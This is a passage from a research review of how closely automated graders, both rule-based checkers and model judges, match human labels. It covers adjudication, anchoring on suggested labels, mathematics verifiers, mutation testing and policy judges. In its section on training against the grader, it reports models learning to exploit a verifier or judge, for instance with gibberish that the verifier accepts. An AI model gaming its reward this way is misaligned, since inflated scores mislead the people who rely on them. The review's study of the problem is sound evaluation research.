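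The loan grader's 0.77 is close to that, but it measures agreement with the reference labels, not between auditors, so it doesn't show that the grader is about as good as an auditor. If the reference labels are correct, each auditor's kappa with them would be about 0.89. A fair comparison has to score the auditors and the grader against the same reference.

Adjudication turns two sets of labels into one. The auditors can discuss each disagreement, or a third person can decide, preferably without seeing the grader's label. A common shortcut is to re-examine only the records on which the grader and the auditor differ. With a yes-or-no label, this can raise the grader's precision and recall but not lower them, because each disagreement either remains or becomes an agreement. If adjudicators overturned 40 of the loan grader's 160 false alarms and 40 of its 180 misses, its precision would rise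 from 0.80 to 0.85 and its recall from 0.78 to 0.83. Some of those corrections may be right, but the shortcut misses any errors that the grader and the auditor share, which are among the 9,460 agreements. Adjudicators can look for these errors by also re-examining a random sample of the agreements.

Adjudicators will be unable to settle some records, perhaps because the documents are illegible or the instructions don't cover the case. The results should include the number of such records. If auditors judged 620 of the loan grader's 800 flags correct and 140 wrong, and could not settle the other 40, precision would be 0.82 with the unsettled records left out. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.78, if all 40 were wrong, to 0.83, if all were correct. Leaving them out may also make the test easier, since records that people can't settle are probably hard for the grader too.

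### When auditors see the grader's label

Checking a model's labels seems quicker than labelling from scratch. Schroeder and colleagues tested how it affects the final labels in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. A control group worked unaided, while other groups saw a model's suggestions as plain text, as text disclosing that they came from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. In each condition, five people labelled each of 200 conversation excerpts, and a theme counted as present if at least three of them chose it.

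The workers largely adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed how often each theme appeared in the final labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the reference, the models' measured performance rose significantly. On the main dataset, workers who saw suggestions took 66 to 91 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for unaided workers, although an extra question about how useful the suggestions were may explain part of the gap. The assisted workers also reported more confidence in their answers.

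A plausible suggestion may be enough to decide a case that could go either way. This seems a more likely explanation than inattention, because the workers failed 11.6% of the built-in comprehension checks and seeing suggestions didn't significantly change that rate. If suggestions do decide close cases, the effect should be smaller for sums than for themes, and it may be smaller for experts than for crowdworkers, but the experiment tested neither prediction.

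Wu and colleagues used the check-the-model design in their study of agent skills. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled 1,220 sets of changes, and two of the authors audited 318 of them: a random sample of 293, plus 25 added because the model had marked at least one label as low-confidence. The auditors worked independently but could see the model's labels and reasons, and each recorded which labels to add or remove. The kappa between the two auditors was 0.83. After they reconciled their differences, the kappa between their consensus and the model's original labels was 0.85.

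On the random sample, the auditors removed 30 of the model's labels and added 136. Measured against the resulting consensus, the model's precision was 95.9% and its recall 83.9%. Wu and colleagues excluded the 25 extra records from these figures because those records were chosen for their weak labels. They warn that the precision is an upper bound, since the auditors started from the model's own labels. The size of any overestimate is unknown. The auditors kept roughly 710 labels, and if they would have rejected 35 of those without seeing the model's labels, precision would be 91%.

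Recall is probably too high as well. Auditors can see a doubtful label and remove it, but to add a missing one they have to think of it themselves, from a list of 46. If the model doesn't assign a correct label and the auditors don't add it, the label is absent from the reference and doesn't count as a miss.

Wu and colleagues treat the kappa of 0.83 as an independent estimate of reliability. That seems too generous, because both auditors started from the same suggestions and would agree whenever they both accepted one, even if it was wrong. The auditors did more than approve suggestions, though. Besides making the 136 additions, they removed 31 of the 38 labels that the model had marked as low-confidence.

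For the *AgentPolicyForge* test set, Claude Sonnet 5 similarly proposed labels and a human reviewer checked them. Shang and colleagues then added a blind check, in which one reviewer judged 100 test episodes using the policies, requests and proposed actions, without seeing the existing labels or any model's verdict. The reviewer agreed with the existing label on 98 episodes, for a kappa of 0.96. Because the reviewer couldn't see the labels, deference to them can't explain this agreement.

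The kappa is high partly because half of the sample consisted of violations. In the loan example with errors in 1% of records, the same 98% agreement gives a kappa of 0.43. The episodes were also easier to judge than a random selection would be, because Shang and colleagues had kept only cases that the program could decide and for which the first reviewer approved the model's label. They had discarded the rest instead of correcting them. Both disagreements involve episodes labeled as violations, and nobody has adjudicated them. Shang and colleagues therefore present the 98% as one reviewer's agreement with existing labels, not as the accuracy of the labels or the agreement between two independent annotators.

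## How closely do automated graders match people on final answers?

The final answer is the easiest part of a record to grade, as long as someone has already worked out the right one. The grader only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. For the loan record, it would compare "approve" with an experienced loan officer's decision on the same application. Most research on this task uses mathematics problems. "Correct" is the positive class here unless stated otherwise.

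### Rules and judges on mathematics

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets that developers use to train models, and collected 8,000 responses from models of varying strength. GPT-4o labeled each response as matching the answer key or not. To test those labels, two people judged 1,000 examples under the same written instructions: 200 from each of the four sets and 200 from a general science set. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with theirs, with an average kappa of 0.93 and an F1 score of 0.98.

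Huang and colleagues then scored three popular rule-based checkers against GPT-4o's labels, using responses from a strong open model. Precision was about 99% or higher on every mathematics set, but recall depended on the checker. The simplest checker, which comes with the VERL training software and mostly compares strings, had the 86% average recall mentioned earlier. Its recall fell to 78% on Skywork-OR1, the hardest mathematics set for all three. The checkers from the Qwen team and Hugging Face can interpret mathematical notation, and their recall averaged 92% and 93%, respectively. On general science, recall was only 58% for Qwen's checker, 47% for Hugging Face's and 35% for VERL's. In one false reject, the key gave an angle as π/4 and the response gave 45°.

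The hybrid sent the answers that Hugging Face's checker had rejected to a small model judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Average recall rose from 93% to 96%, while average precision fell from 99.5% to 98.0%. Most of the drop in precision came from Skywork-OR1, where the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

That judge would have been a poor grader by itself, with an average recall of 76%. A larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 93% of all correct answers, but only 51% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected.

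Most of this comparison with people is indirect, because people tested GPT-4o, whose labels were then used to test the checkers and judges. An F1 score of 0.98 means GPT-4o and a person disagree about four times for every 100 answers that both call correct. The hybrid's gain over the rules is smaller than that, at under three in every 100 correct answers. The ranking of the graders is more reliable than their exact scores, because they were all tested against the same labels. But a model judge that shared some of GPT-4o's mistakes would score too high.

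### Graders scored directly against people

Two unrelated benchmarks, both called *VerifyBench*, use human labels throughout. The first, by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, split evenly between four types of answer. At least two people labelled every response, and another person settled their disagreements.

Hugging Face's checker, math-verify, had an accuracy of 85.6% on numbers, 75.6% on algebraic expressions, 55.0% on multiple choice and 51.6% on free text. Guessing would score 50%. When half the responses are correct, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so if math-verify accepted no wrong answers, its recall on free text would be about 3%. Records avoid part of this problem because a verdict field that permits only "approve" or "reject" needs no interpretation, but a field for the reasons behind the verdict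 would be as hard to match as any other free text.

The accuracy of model judges varied much less by answer type. GPT-OSS-120B, the best model judge Yan and colleagues tested, judged 95.9% of responses correctly overall, ranging from 99% on multiple choice to 91% on free text. Judges often made mistakes when an answer listed several values in a different order from the answer key, or when an equation needed simplifying before comparison.

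GPT-4o scored 93.2% on the same set, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.86. It did far worse on a second set of 1,000 responses, which Yan and colleagues selected because five other models had split three to two over them. GPT-4o was right on 72.6% of these, while a program that rejected everything would have scored 70.9%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B reached 87.9% on these contested responses, so GPT-4o's score no longer shows how well judges can do. It still matters for the labels in Huang and colleagues' work. GPT-4o is probably least reliable on the unusual answers that rules reject, and how much a judge adds to a hybrid depends on those answers.

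The contested set is a poor test of the five models used to select it. On every item, at least two of the five were wrong, so their scores were bound to be low. Qwen3-32B, one of the five, scored 95.8% on the first set and 71.8% on the contested set.

The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with responses from a single model. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels. The graders included xVerify, a family of small models that only compare answers with a key. The 8-billion-parameter version had an overall accuracy of 90%, but its recall was 96.5% in chemistry and only 55.8% in mathematics.

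Li and colleagues also found that general models tend to be more lenient than specialised ones. Qwen2.5-7B had a recall of 94%, compared with 85% for xVerify-8B. Qwen2.5-7B must have accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers and xVerify-8B about 6%, given the published accuracy and the share of correct answers. When Li and colleagues raised the limit on what Qwen2.5-7B could write before its verdict from eight tokens to 4,000, its recall fell from 94% to 76%. A published score therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and output limit, and a team that changes either should measure again.

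A grader can look better on its developers' own tests than on other data. *xVerify* (2025) reported that even its smallest model beat every other method except GPT-4o, on data that GPT-4o and human annotators had labelled over several rounds. On the human labels of Yan and colleagues, that model scored 82.5%, well behind general models such as GPT-4o-mini at 92.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version of xVerify scored 92.0%.

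### When rules and a judge disagree

Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had people judge only responses on which two automated graders, math-verify and OpenAI's o3, disagreed. The problems have complex answers, such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. Of the 200 responses sampled, math-verify had accepted half and o3 the other half. Two people judged each response, and the 168 on which they agreed became a test set called Principia VerifyBench.

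People sided with o3 on 94% of the 168 disagreements and with math-verify on 6%. Exactly one of the two is right in each disagreement, so these figures must add up to 100%. They don't measure how often either grader is right on ordinary answers, and the sample excludes every response that both graded wrongly.

The disputes do reveal a weakness in the rules that didn't show up with short answers. People judged 93 of the 168 responses wrong, and math-verify had accepted 88 of those. Half the original sample came from responses that only math-verify accepted, so the 88 doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But the near-perfect precision that Huang and colleagues measured may not extend to complicated answers.

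### What share of what?

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, on more than 250,000 mathematics problems with four responses each. The checker rejected 226,000 correctly formatted responses. Two model judges re-examined these, and both called 87,000 (38.5%) correct. People reviewed 200 of those 87,000 and found one mistake. They didn't review the answers that the judges had left as wrong, so the true share of correct answers among the rejected responses could be higher.

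According to the abstract of *TinyV*, over 38% of model-generated responses suffer from false negatives, but the figure (38.5%) is the share of rejected responses that were correct. Recall also depends on how many correct responses the checker accepted. Prime Verifier had about a million responses to grade, so if, apart from those rejections, it accepted nearly all the rest and they were correct, its recall would be about 90%.

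Recall can be much lower even when a similar share of rejections is wrong. *StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn olympiad-level problem solving from textbooks, sends answers that its rules reject to a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of 6,720 answers from one model, the rules accepted 739 and rejected 5,981, and the judge marked 1,753 of the rejected answers correct. That is 29% of rejections, a smaller share than in *TinyV*, but the rules' recall is only 739 / (739 + 1,753), or 30%.

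No person labelled these answers. The 30% is calculated using the hybrid's own output as the truth, and *StudyBench* assumes that the rules have a precision of 1. The 30% measures how much the judge changes the result, but a lenient judge would also make the rules' recall look low.

### A checker for structured outputs

The closest match to grading records is in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains*. In its tasks, an AI agent must rebuild a piece of scientific software, and a program compares the agent's outputs with the original's. Categories must match exactly, numbers must fall within a tolerance, and three-dimensional shapes have their own comparison functions.

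After fixing the program's thresholds, the researchers tested it on 1,200 altered outputs from 100 tasks. They had designed 400 of the alterations to be harmless and 800 to make the output wrong, which set each output's label in advance. The program agreed with 99.25% of the labels and made nine errors. It accepted two invalid structured outputs, both circuit values that differed from the reference by one unit but stayed within the tolerance. The other seven errors involved shapes. The program wrongly rejected six of the 24 valid shapes, all of which had the same surface as the reference but were divided into different triangles.

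Two people then judged 200 of the outputs without seeing the preset labels or the program's verdicts. They agreed on 192 and resolved the rest. The program matched their final judgment on 196. It accepted two of the 100 wrong outputs and rejected two of the 100 valid ones. The people also overruled four of the preset labels, which shows that deliberately planting a fault doesn't always produce one.

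The comparison is direct and well blinded, but the sample is small. Two false accepts out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 7%. Half of the outputs were valid. If only 5% had been, as might happen on hard tasks, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.72.

### Newer judges

Many of the scores above are for models that developers have since replaced. Papers from 2026 often include a small human check of a newer judge, and the results vary more than one would expect from the models' ages.

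*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for questions about long documents, compared several automated judges with people on 150 answers. All the judges were more than 96% accurate, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, reached 97.3% with a kappa of 0.95. The human annotators agreed with one another at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) reported a weaker result for GPT-5.4-mini. Three annotators with PhD-level training reviewed 100 of its verdicts on open-ended answers, and the majority agreed with 83% of them. With so few items, the true rate could be from about 74% to 89%. The annotators also had to decide whether an answer left out something critical, which leaves more room for disagreement than judging whether two numbers are equal. Their agreement with one another was also moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people)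 of 0.76.

In *D3-Gym* (2026), which builds tasks from real scientific data analyses, one author labelled 52 outputs and compared the labels with GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.87. The author rejected about 21 of the outputs, and GPT-5.2 accepted none of them. A judge that accepted 13% of wrong outputs would still have a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting all 21.

In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), two people checked 300 verdicts by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on questions about videos. The judge agreed with them 95.8% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other (93.7%). But both people could see the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised their agreement with it. The experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara suggests that seeing a suggested label pulls people's labels towards it.

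The percentages also don't show directly that both people overruled the judge on just three of the 300 answers. The two people agreed with each other on 93.7% of answers, so they differed on 19, and on each of those exactly one of them disagreed with the judge. The judge's 95.8% agreement with them leaves 25 disagreements in 600 individual judgments. Subtracting the 19 leaves six, two for each answer on which both people overruled the judge. When people start from the same verdict and each changes a few cases, the judge will easily seem more consistent with them than they are with each other.

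The table groups the main results by who supplied the reference labels.

| Study | Reference labels | Items | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | People | 2,000 responses, half correct | math-verify | Accuracy 67% |
| Yan and colleagues | People | Same | GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy 96% |
| Yan and colleagues | People | 1,000 contested responses | GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy 88% |
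| Li and colleagues | People | 3,989 responses | xVerify-8B | Accuracy 90%, recall 85% |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | People | 168 disputes between o3 and math-verify | GPT-OSS-120B | Precision 97%, recall 92% |
| *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* | People, blinded | 200 outputs | Program | Agreement 98% |
| *DocScope* | People | 150 answers | Qwen3.6-Plus | Accuracy 97% |
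| *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* | People | 100 verdicts | GPT-5.4-mini | Agreement 83% |
| *D3-Gym* | One author | 52 outputs | GPT-5.2 | Precision 100%, recall 87% |
| *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* | People who saw the verdict | 300 verdicts | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Agreement 96% |
| *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* | Preset | 1,200 altered outputs | Program | Agreement 99% |
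| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Subset of 8,000 responses | Hugging Face's rules | Precision 99.5%, recall 93% |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Same | Rules, then a small judge | Precision 98%, recall 96% |
| Xu and colleagues | Two models | 226,000 rejected responses | Prime Verifier | 38.5% of rejections were correct answers |
| *StudyBench* | The hybrid itself | 6,720 answers | Rules | Recall 30% |

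### When a model trains against the grader

All of these tests use answers from models that were not being optimized to score well with the grader being tested. Huang and colleagues also used graders to reward Qwen2.5-7B while it trained on mathematics problems. The model averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks when rewarded by Hugging Face's checker alone and 57.3% when rewarded by the hybrid with the small, untrained judge, though training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer.

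Huang and colleagues trained this same judge further on GPT-4o's labels to make the verifier described earlier, which a model learned to exploit after about 450 rounds. They noticed the problem because the verifier's rewards drifted away from those GPT-4o gave the same answers. In the fixed test, this second hybrid had the same precision as the first and a higher average recall (97% instead of 96%), so those scores alone would have favored it, but the model's best score in training was only 55.6%.

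The problem appeared on more than one dataset. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged after about 400 rounds, and the best score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% for rules alone. On general science, they diverged after about 200 rounds. The model trained on general science scored 35.9% on a science test, down from 36.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues tested the judges for weaknesses by giving them deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. In the six groups of bad answers that they highlight, the further-trained judge accepted 11% to 35%, and the original judge accepted 5% to 26%. Yet nothing went wrong when the original judge supplied the rewards. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find the judge's flaws, in which case a stronger model might find them.

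One judge, xVerify-3B, did well in both tests. It gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, and it accepted at most 1.1% of the bad answers in any of the six groups. When it supplied rewards as part of a hybrid, they stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The training result comes from a single run and again uses GPT-4o as the reference, so it isn't evidence of agreement with people under the same pressure.

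Static scores are still useful. Yan and colleagues trained a smaller model with five different graders, none specially trained for the task, whose accuracy ranged from 61% to 95%. Graders with higher VerifyBench scores generally produced larger improvements, and some weak graders made the model worse. A static test can apparently rule out a bad grader, but it did not predict that one of Huang and colleagues' two hybrids would fail, since their scores were only about a point apart.

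A grader can also improve training on one kind of problem and harm it on another. General-verifier, a small specialised model, was among the best in the fixed tests of Huang and colleagues. On general science, training with a hybrid of rules and general-verifier gave a score of 45.0%, compared with 41.4% for rules alone. But when Aggarwal and colleagues used general-verifier to reward a model learning to produce complex mathematical objects, the model's average score fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score rose to 31.8%.

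On Principia VerifyBench, those two graders had almost the same recall, 93% and 92%, but general-verifier passed 14 wrong answers and GPT-OSS-120B passed two. Aggarwal and colleagues did not test whether this difference caused the poor training result, but it fits the pattern Huang and colleagues reported, where the damage came from rewarding wrong answers. To avoid such rewards, *StudyBench* uses only its strict rules for training, despite their 30% recall, and keeps the model judge for scoring the leaderboard.

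### Without an answer key

Much of the agreement in these studies depends on the answer key. When Yan and colleagues removed it from the judges' instructions, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, because the judge had to work out the right answer itself. Graders must also assign most labels on a record without an answer key. A bank may have the right verdict, but it is unlikely to have a list of every claim that a model should have left out.

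*PROBE* (2026) shows how low agreement can be. Two of its authors labelled 208 cases in which an AI agent might have broken a written policy, and they disagreed on only one. On the other 207, they found 42 violations and the model judge reported 159. With "violation" as the positive class, the judge's recall was 90% but its precision was 24%, and its kappa with the human labels works out at about 0.08. Because the two people agreed on almost every case, ambiguity in the policies probably doesn't explain the judge's 121 false alarms.

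## Which categories of reasoning error can rules settle, and which need judgment?

A program can settle a category of error when the record and its inputs contain everything needed to decide, and someone has written down exactly what counts as an error. Wrong sums meet both conditions, but unsupported claims often lack an exact definition. The most detailed test of which categories rules can settle comes from VERA, a grader that Hu and colleagues built for records about software security. They separately measured each of VERA's eight stages, which each cover one category of reasoning error.

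### VERA's eight stages

VERA checks explanations of memory and resource faults in C and C++ code. One such fault is a use-after-free, in which a program uses memory it has already released. Hu and colleagues describe these faults as changes of state: memory is allocated, later freed, and must not be used after that. The model under test must write its explanation in these terms so that a program can compare each claimed change with the code.

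In their example with the outdated comment, a function looks up a cache entry and calls `cache_remove`, which deletes the entry's key from an index. The function then lowers the entry's reference count and, if the count reaches zero, releases the entry's name and the entry itself. The real fault comes after that, when the function writes the released name to a log. The comment beside `cache_remove` suggests that this call already removes the entry, so the model recorded the entry as freed there and placed the fault on the next line, where the function reads the count.

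| Stage | What it checks | Checked by | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Scope | The record lists all relevant variables and memory operations, and invents none | Program | Flag: both releases and the later use of the name are missing |
| S2 Assumptions | The code supports each claim | Model | Flag: nothing shows that `cache_remove` releases the entry |
| S3 Paths | The record declares every execution path that it uses | Program | Pass |
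| S4 Dead code | No step relies on code that can never run | Program | Pass |
| S5 Trace coverage | The trace includes every listed operation on the variables it follows | Program | Pass |
| S6 State transitions | Each change of state fits the operation and its place in the code | Program | Flag: `cache_remove` cannot change the entry to "freed" |
| S7 Aliases | Two pointers to the same memory change state together | Model | Pass |
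| S8 Verdict | The trace, the claimed fault and the verdict agree | Program and model | Pass |

Hu and colleagues describe the three flags and explain why S5 does not raise the same issue as S1. The other passes follow from the record.

S2 and S6 catch the same mistake in different ways. In S2, a model decides whether the code supports the claim about `cache_remove`. S6 ignores the comment and looks for an operation that releases memory, and `cache_remove` isn't one. This works because the excerpt includes the body of `cache_remove`. If that code were elsewhere in the project, a program with only the excerpt could not tell whether the claim was true, and an analyst would have to find the code.

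In stage S8, a program checks that the trace contains the state changes the claimed fault requires and that the verdict matches the claim, while a model checks whether the written justification fits the trace. The record passes because its reasoning is consistent with its false premise. If the entry had been freed, reading its count would be a use-after-free, and the verdict "vulnerable" would follow.

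A record's outcome is "major errors" if any stage fails and "minor errors" if there are only warnings, such as one about a function whose code is missing from the excerpt. VERA sets aside records it cannot parse.

### Planting errors to test the grader

Hu and colleagues had no human labels for the errors in these records, so they used mutation testing, a method from software engineering. They copied sound or nearly sound records, planted one known error in each copy, and counted how often VERA found it. In the loan record, the equivalent would be changing "900 + 360 = 1260" to "900 + 360 = 1360" and checking whether recomputation flags it.

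Thirteen kinds of edit, called mutation operators, produced 2,768 altered records, or mutants, from records written by Claude Sonnet 5. Some operators remove a variable from a record's list or insert one that doesn't exist. Others reverse the order of two state changes, erase the link between two pointers or flip the verdict. Each stage's recall is the share of mutants aimed at that stage that it flags, and its off-target false-positive rate is the share of mutants aimed at other stages that it flags.

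The table shows the range of results across five classes of fault. The last two columns give results for an alternative audit of the same mutants, in which the model Mistral Large handles all eight stages.

| Stage | VERA: recall | VERA: off-target false positives | All-model audit: recall | All-model audit: off-target false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 Scope | 0.53–0.68 | 0.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.00–0.02 |
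| S2 Assumptions | 0.20–1.00, depending on the judge | 0.00–0.14 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.00–0.09 |
| S3 Paths | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.09–0.26 |
| S4 Dead code | 0.44–0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.15–0.22 |
| S5 Trace coverage | 0.59–0.71 | 0.00 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| S6 State transitions | 1.00 | 0.01–0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| S7 Aliases | 0.17–1.00, depending on the judge | 0.01–0.25 | 0.50–1.00 | 0.01–0.06 |
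| S8 Verdict | 1.00 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.89–1.00 | 0.14–0.19 |

VERA's programs find every planted error in paths, state transitions and verdicts. They miss a third or more of the scope errors, partly by design. A missing operation counts as a failure only if it is an explicit call to a known memory function, and less certain cases produce a warning. The dead-code stage detects only obvious cases such as `if (0)`. Its recall is about 0.90 for three classes of fault but 0.58 and 0.44 for the two kinds of leak.

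In the two stages that VERA leaves to a model, recall depends most on which model is the judge. GPT-4.1 found 20% to 47% of the planted assumptions, DeepSeek-V3 41% to 55% and Mistral Large 90% to 100%. For aliases, recall ranged from 17% to 100%. The results table doesn't include counts by stage, but the alias recalls are all close to simple fractions such as 1/6 and 3/4, so there were probably few alias mutants.

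These two categories, alias errors and assumptions, are hard for different reasons. Whether two pointers share memory has a definite answer, but finding it can require the whole program, and VERA has only an excerpt. Better analysis of more code could let rules settle many alias errors. Assumptions are less clear-cut. Sonnet 5 labeled one function safe because, according to its explanation, kernel code always calls it with a valid argument by accepted convention. A reviewer could treat that as an unsupported claim or as ordinary expertise. Two security experts who read free-form explanations by four models found unverifiable claims like this, about other functions or project conventions, in 19% to 34% of the explanations.

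Parts of the paper's text do not match its table. The text gives VERA's recall on trace coverage as 91.5%, but the highest value in the table is 0.71. The text reports no false positives for state transitions, but the table shows 1% to 5%. The recall range it gives for assumptions, 0.20 to 0.47, applies only to GPT-4.1. The text also says VERA matches or beats the all-model audit at every stage that relies mainly on programs. The table contradicts this for scope and trace coverage, where Mistral Large found nearly every planted error with almost no off-target flags.

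The programs offer stability, but the results don't support a general claim that they detect more errors. On state transitions, the all-model audit found every planted error with Mistral Large but between none and half of them with GPT-4.1, depending on the class of error. A team that relies on a model judge therefore has to test how well it detects errors, and test again when the model changes.

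### Why planted errors are not natural errors

VERA's rules score perfectly partly because the same researchers wrote both the rules and the errors used to test them. For example, one operator makes a step refer to an undeclared path, and rule S3 checks for undeclared paths. A recall of 1.00 confirms that the program works as written, but it is weak evidence of how well the rules catch errors that models make unprompted.

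Hu and colleagues anticipated this objection. All but 21 of the 41,365 complaints that their three model judges made about unaltered records fitted one of the eight categories. But a complaint can fit a category even if the stage for that category doesn't detect the problem. Of the 8,787 complaints about paths, 91% concerned vague conditions for taking a path, whereas the description of S3 mentions only undeclared paths. One operator makes a condition vague, but Hu and colleagues don't explain how a program would recognise vagueness.

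The false-positive rates are also probably too low. Hu and colleagues preferred to start from records in which VERA had found no errors, and they ignored any errors already present in the originals, so a rule's wrong flags on ordinary records would rarely be counted as false positives. S8 flagged between 50% and 69% of each model's unaltered records. Some or most of these flags may be correct, but no human auditor has checked them.

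The paper's headline figure has the same limitation. Hu and colleagues report that judges of free-form explanations miss 87% of the reasoning errors VERA detects, but this figure treats VERA's flags as correct. The judges also read a different text from the one VERA graded, because the model explained itself once in prose and once as a record. The 87% therefore measures disagreement between two graders, either of which could be wrong.

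Planted errors can also mislead if the test has no clean records for comparison. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a support desk that handles refunds and planted six kinds of fault in correct runs, each with a single edit. Four of the six kinds left the final reply unchanged, so a model judge that read only the customer's request and the reply could not have detected them. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of the faults in those four categories, and it flagged the same replies just as often when the run behind them was clean.

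To correct for this, Mohammadi subtracts one flag rate from the other:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

The result was zero for those four categories. A smaller judge, told to check every step, flagged 397 of 400 runs, which gave it a recall of 0.99 but a paired discrimination of about zero. When the larger judge received all the steps and was told to check them, it flagged all 200 faults in those four categories and none of 100 clean runs.

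Even a well-controlled result may not carry over to natural errors. In a later run, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a model operated the support desk, Mohammadi's rules and a check of the outcome found 13 faulty runs, all early stops. The judge caught only six. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read like a solution. The planted early stops all ended with a promise to get back to the customer, which is easier to spot.

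*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) compares mutation testing with human labels. The judges it tests look for mistakes in class diagrams, which show the main concepts in a piece of software and how they relate. For the mutation testing, the researchers planted defects in 547 diagrams and counted how many each judge found. Separately, people assessed 428 issues that the judges had reported in ten unaltered diagrams.

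| Judge | Planted defects found | Reported issues that people judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| gemma4:e4b | 73.4% | 31.6% |
| gpt-5-mini | 86.6% | 35.5% |
| gpt-5.3-codex | 87.1% | 63.7% |

The two GPT models look equally good on planted defects, but nearly two-thirds of the issues gpt-5-mini reported in ordinary diagrams were invalid. A judge that reports many issues is more likely to include the planted one. Across six combinations of model and prompt, 11 of 15 pairs ranked in the same order on both measures, and the correlation was 0.62. With only six combinations, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

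The human labels in this comparison are themselves unreliable. Annotators with relevant training gave the same label to 65% of the issues, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32, and another annotator had to settle the rest. Planted defects avoid that problem only if they are real defects. Delcourt and colleagues inspected 79 difficult mutants and found that ten had barely harmed the diagram. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) generates such tests automatically. Before using each one, it therefore checks whether the planned edit suits what the judge is supposed to score and whether the edited text carries out the plan.

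### A judge tested policy by policy

*PROBE* includes a comparison with people for each category, which VERA's evaluation lacks. The researchers trained a model to pose as an airline customer and provoke a booking assistant into breaking its policies. Programs graded compliance with 16 of the 20 policies. The researchers added a model judge for the other four, which seemed to require understanding the conversation.

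The 208 cases that two of the authors labelled, with a kappa of 0.985 between them, all fell under these four policies. The judge's precision of 24% is an overall figure, and it varied widely by policy:

| Policy | Judge's precision |
|---|---|
| Get explicit confirmation before changing a booking | 0% |
| Suggest a round trip where a return is plausible | 12% |
| Do not reveal internal pricing | 18% |
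| Mention premium options when available | 65% |

The judge did worst on the confirmation policy, which a program can largely check. An assistant can break this policy only by changing something, and it almost never changed anything. The rule that later replaced the judge checks for an action that changes a booking and then for an earlier confirmation. Deciding whether "sounds good" counts as explicit confirmation might need judgment, but the judge's errors suggest that it got the simpler part wrong, which was whether the assistant had changed anything, a question that needs no judgment.

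Before the human study, the researchers had tested the judge only for consistency. Repeated calls on 50 conversations gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a judge can misapply a policy in the same way every time. Agreement among several judges is no better evidence of accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a scoring guide made a panel of model judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

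The judge's errors also affected training, since its labels formed part of the reward. With one training method, the number of confirmation violations that the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302 during training, but the rule confirmed none of them. The simulated customer had apparently learned to produce conversations that the judge would flag, much as Huang and colleagues' model learned to produce gibberish that a verifier would accept.

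The researchers then re-scored every method using rules for all 20 policies. Their main measure is coverage, the share of policies for which the simulated customer provoked at least one violation. Coverage for the best of the trained models fell from 60% to 55%, a difference of only the confirmation policy. An untrained model stayed at 35%, and no method changed rank.

The judge was poor, but this made little difference, mostly because a policy counts as covered if it has one genuine violation, however many false alarms there are. The judge's errors would have distorted a count of violations much more.

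The re-scoring removes the judge's errors but doesn't show that the new rules are right. For three of the four policies, the rules search the assistant's reply for patterns and compare it with the booking data. A rule that looks for the word "premium" could miss an offer of "more legroom for $80" and report a violation. *PROBE* acknowledges that the rules may miss violations that depend on meaning. It reports no comparison between the rules and the two annotators, though the 208 labels would have made one easy.

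### How much of a label can a rule cover?

Given results like these, evaluators may want a program to assign every label it can. *interwhen* (2026) describes one way to do this. A strong model turns a written policy into checking code once, in advance, and people confirm that the formal specification matches the policy and contains no conflicting rules. The resulting checks are repeatable, and the work of writing them is spread over every later use.

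*NOMOS* (2026), which turns policies into checks on an agent's actions, offers evidence for both rules and judgment. The rules and a model judge disagreed 77 times, and in 30 of those cases the judge had made a mistake about a structural clause, which favours the rules. But the judge also flagged 14 actions that the rules had passed, under parts of the policy that nobody had encoded, including a price that should have been recalculated. *NOMOS* therefore reports compliance with the encoded clauses (16 in one set and 11 in another), not with the whole policy.

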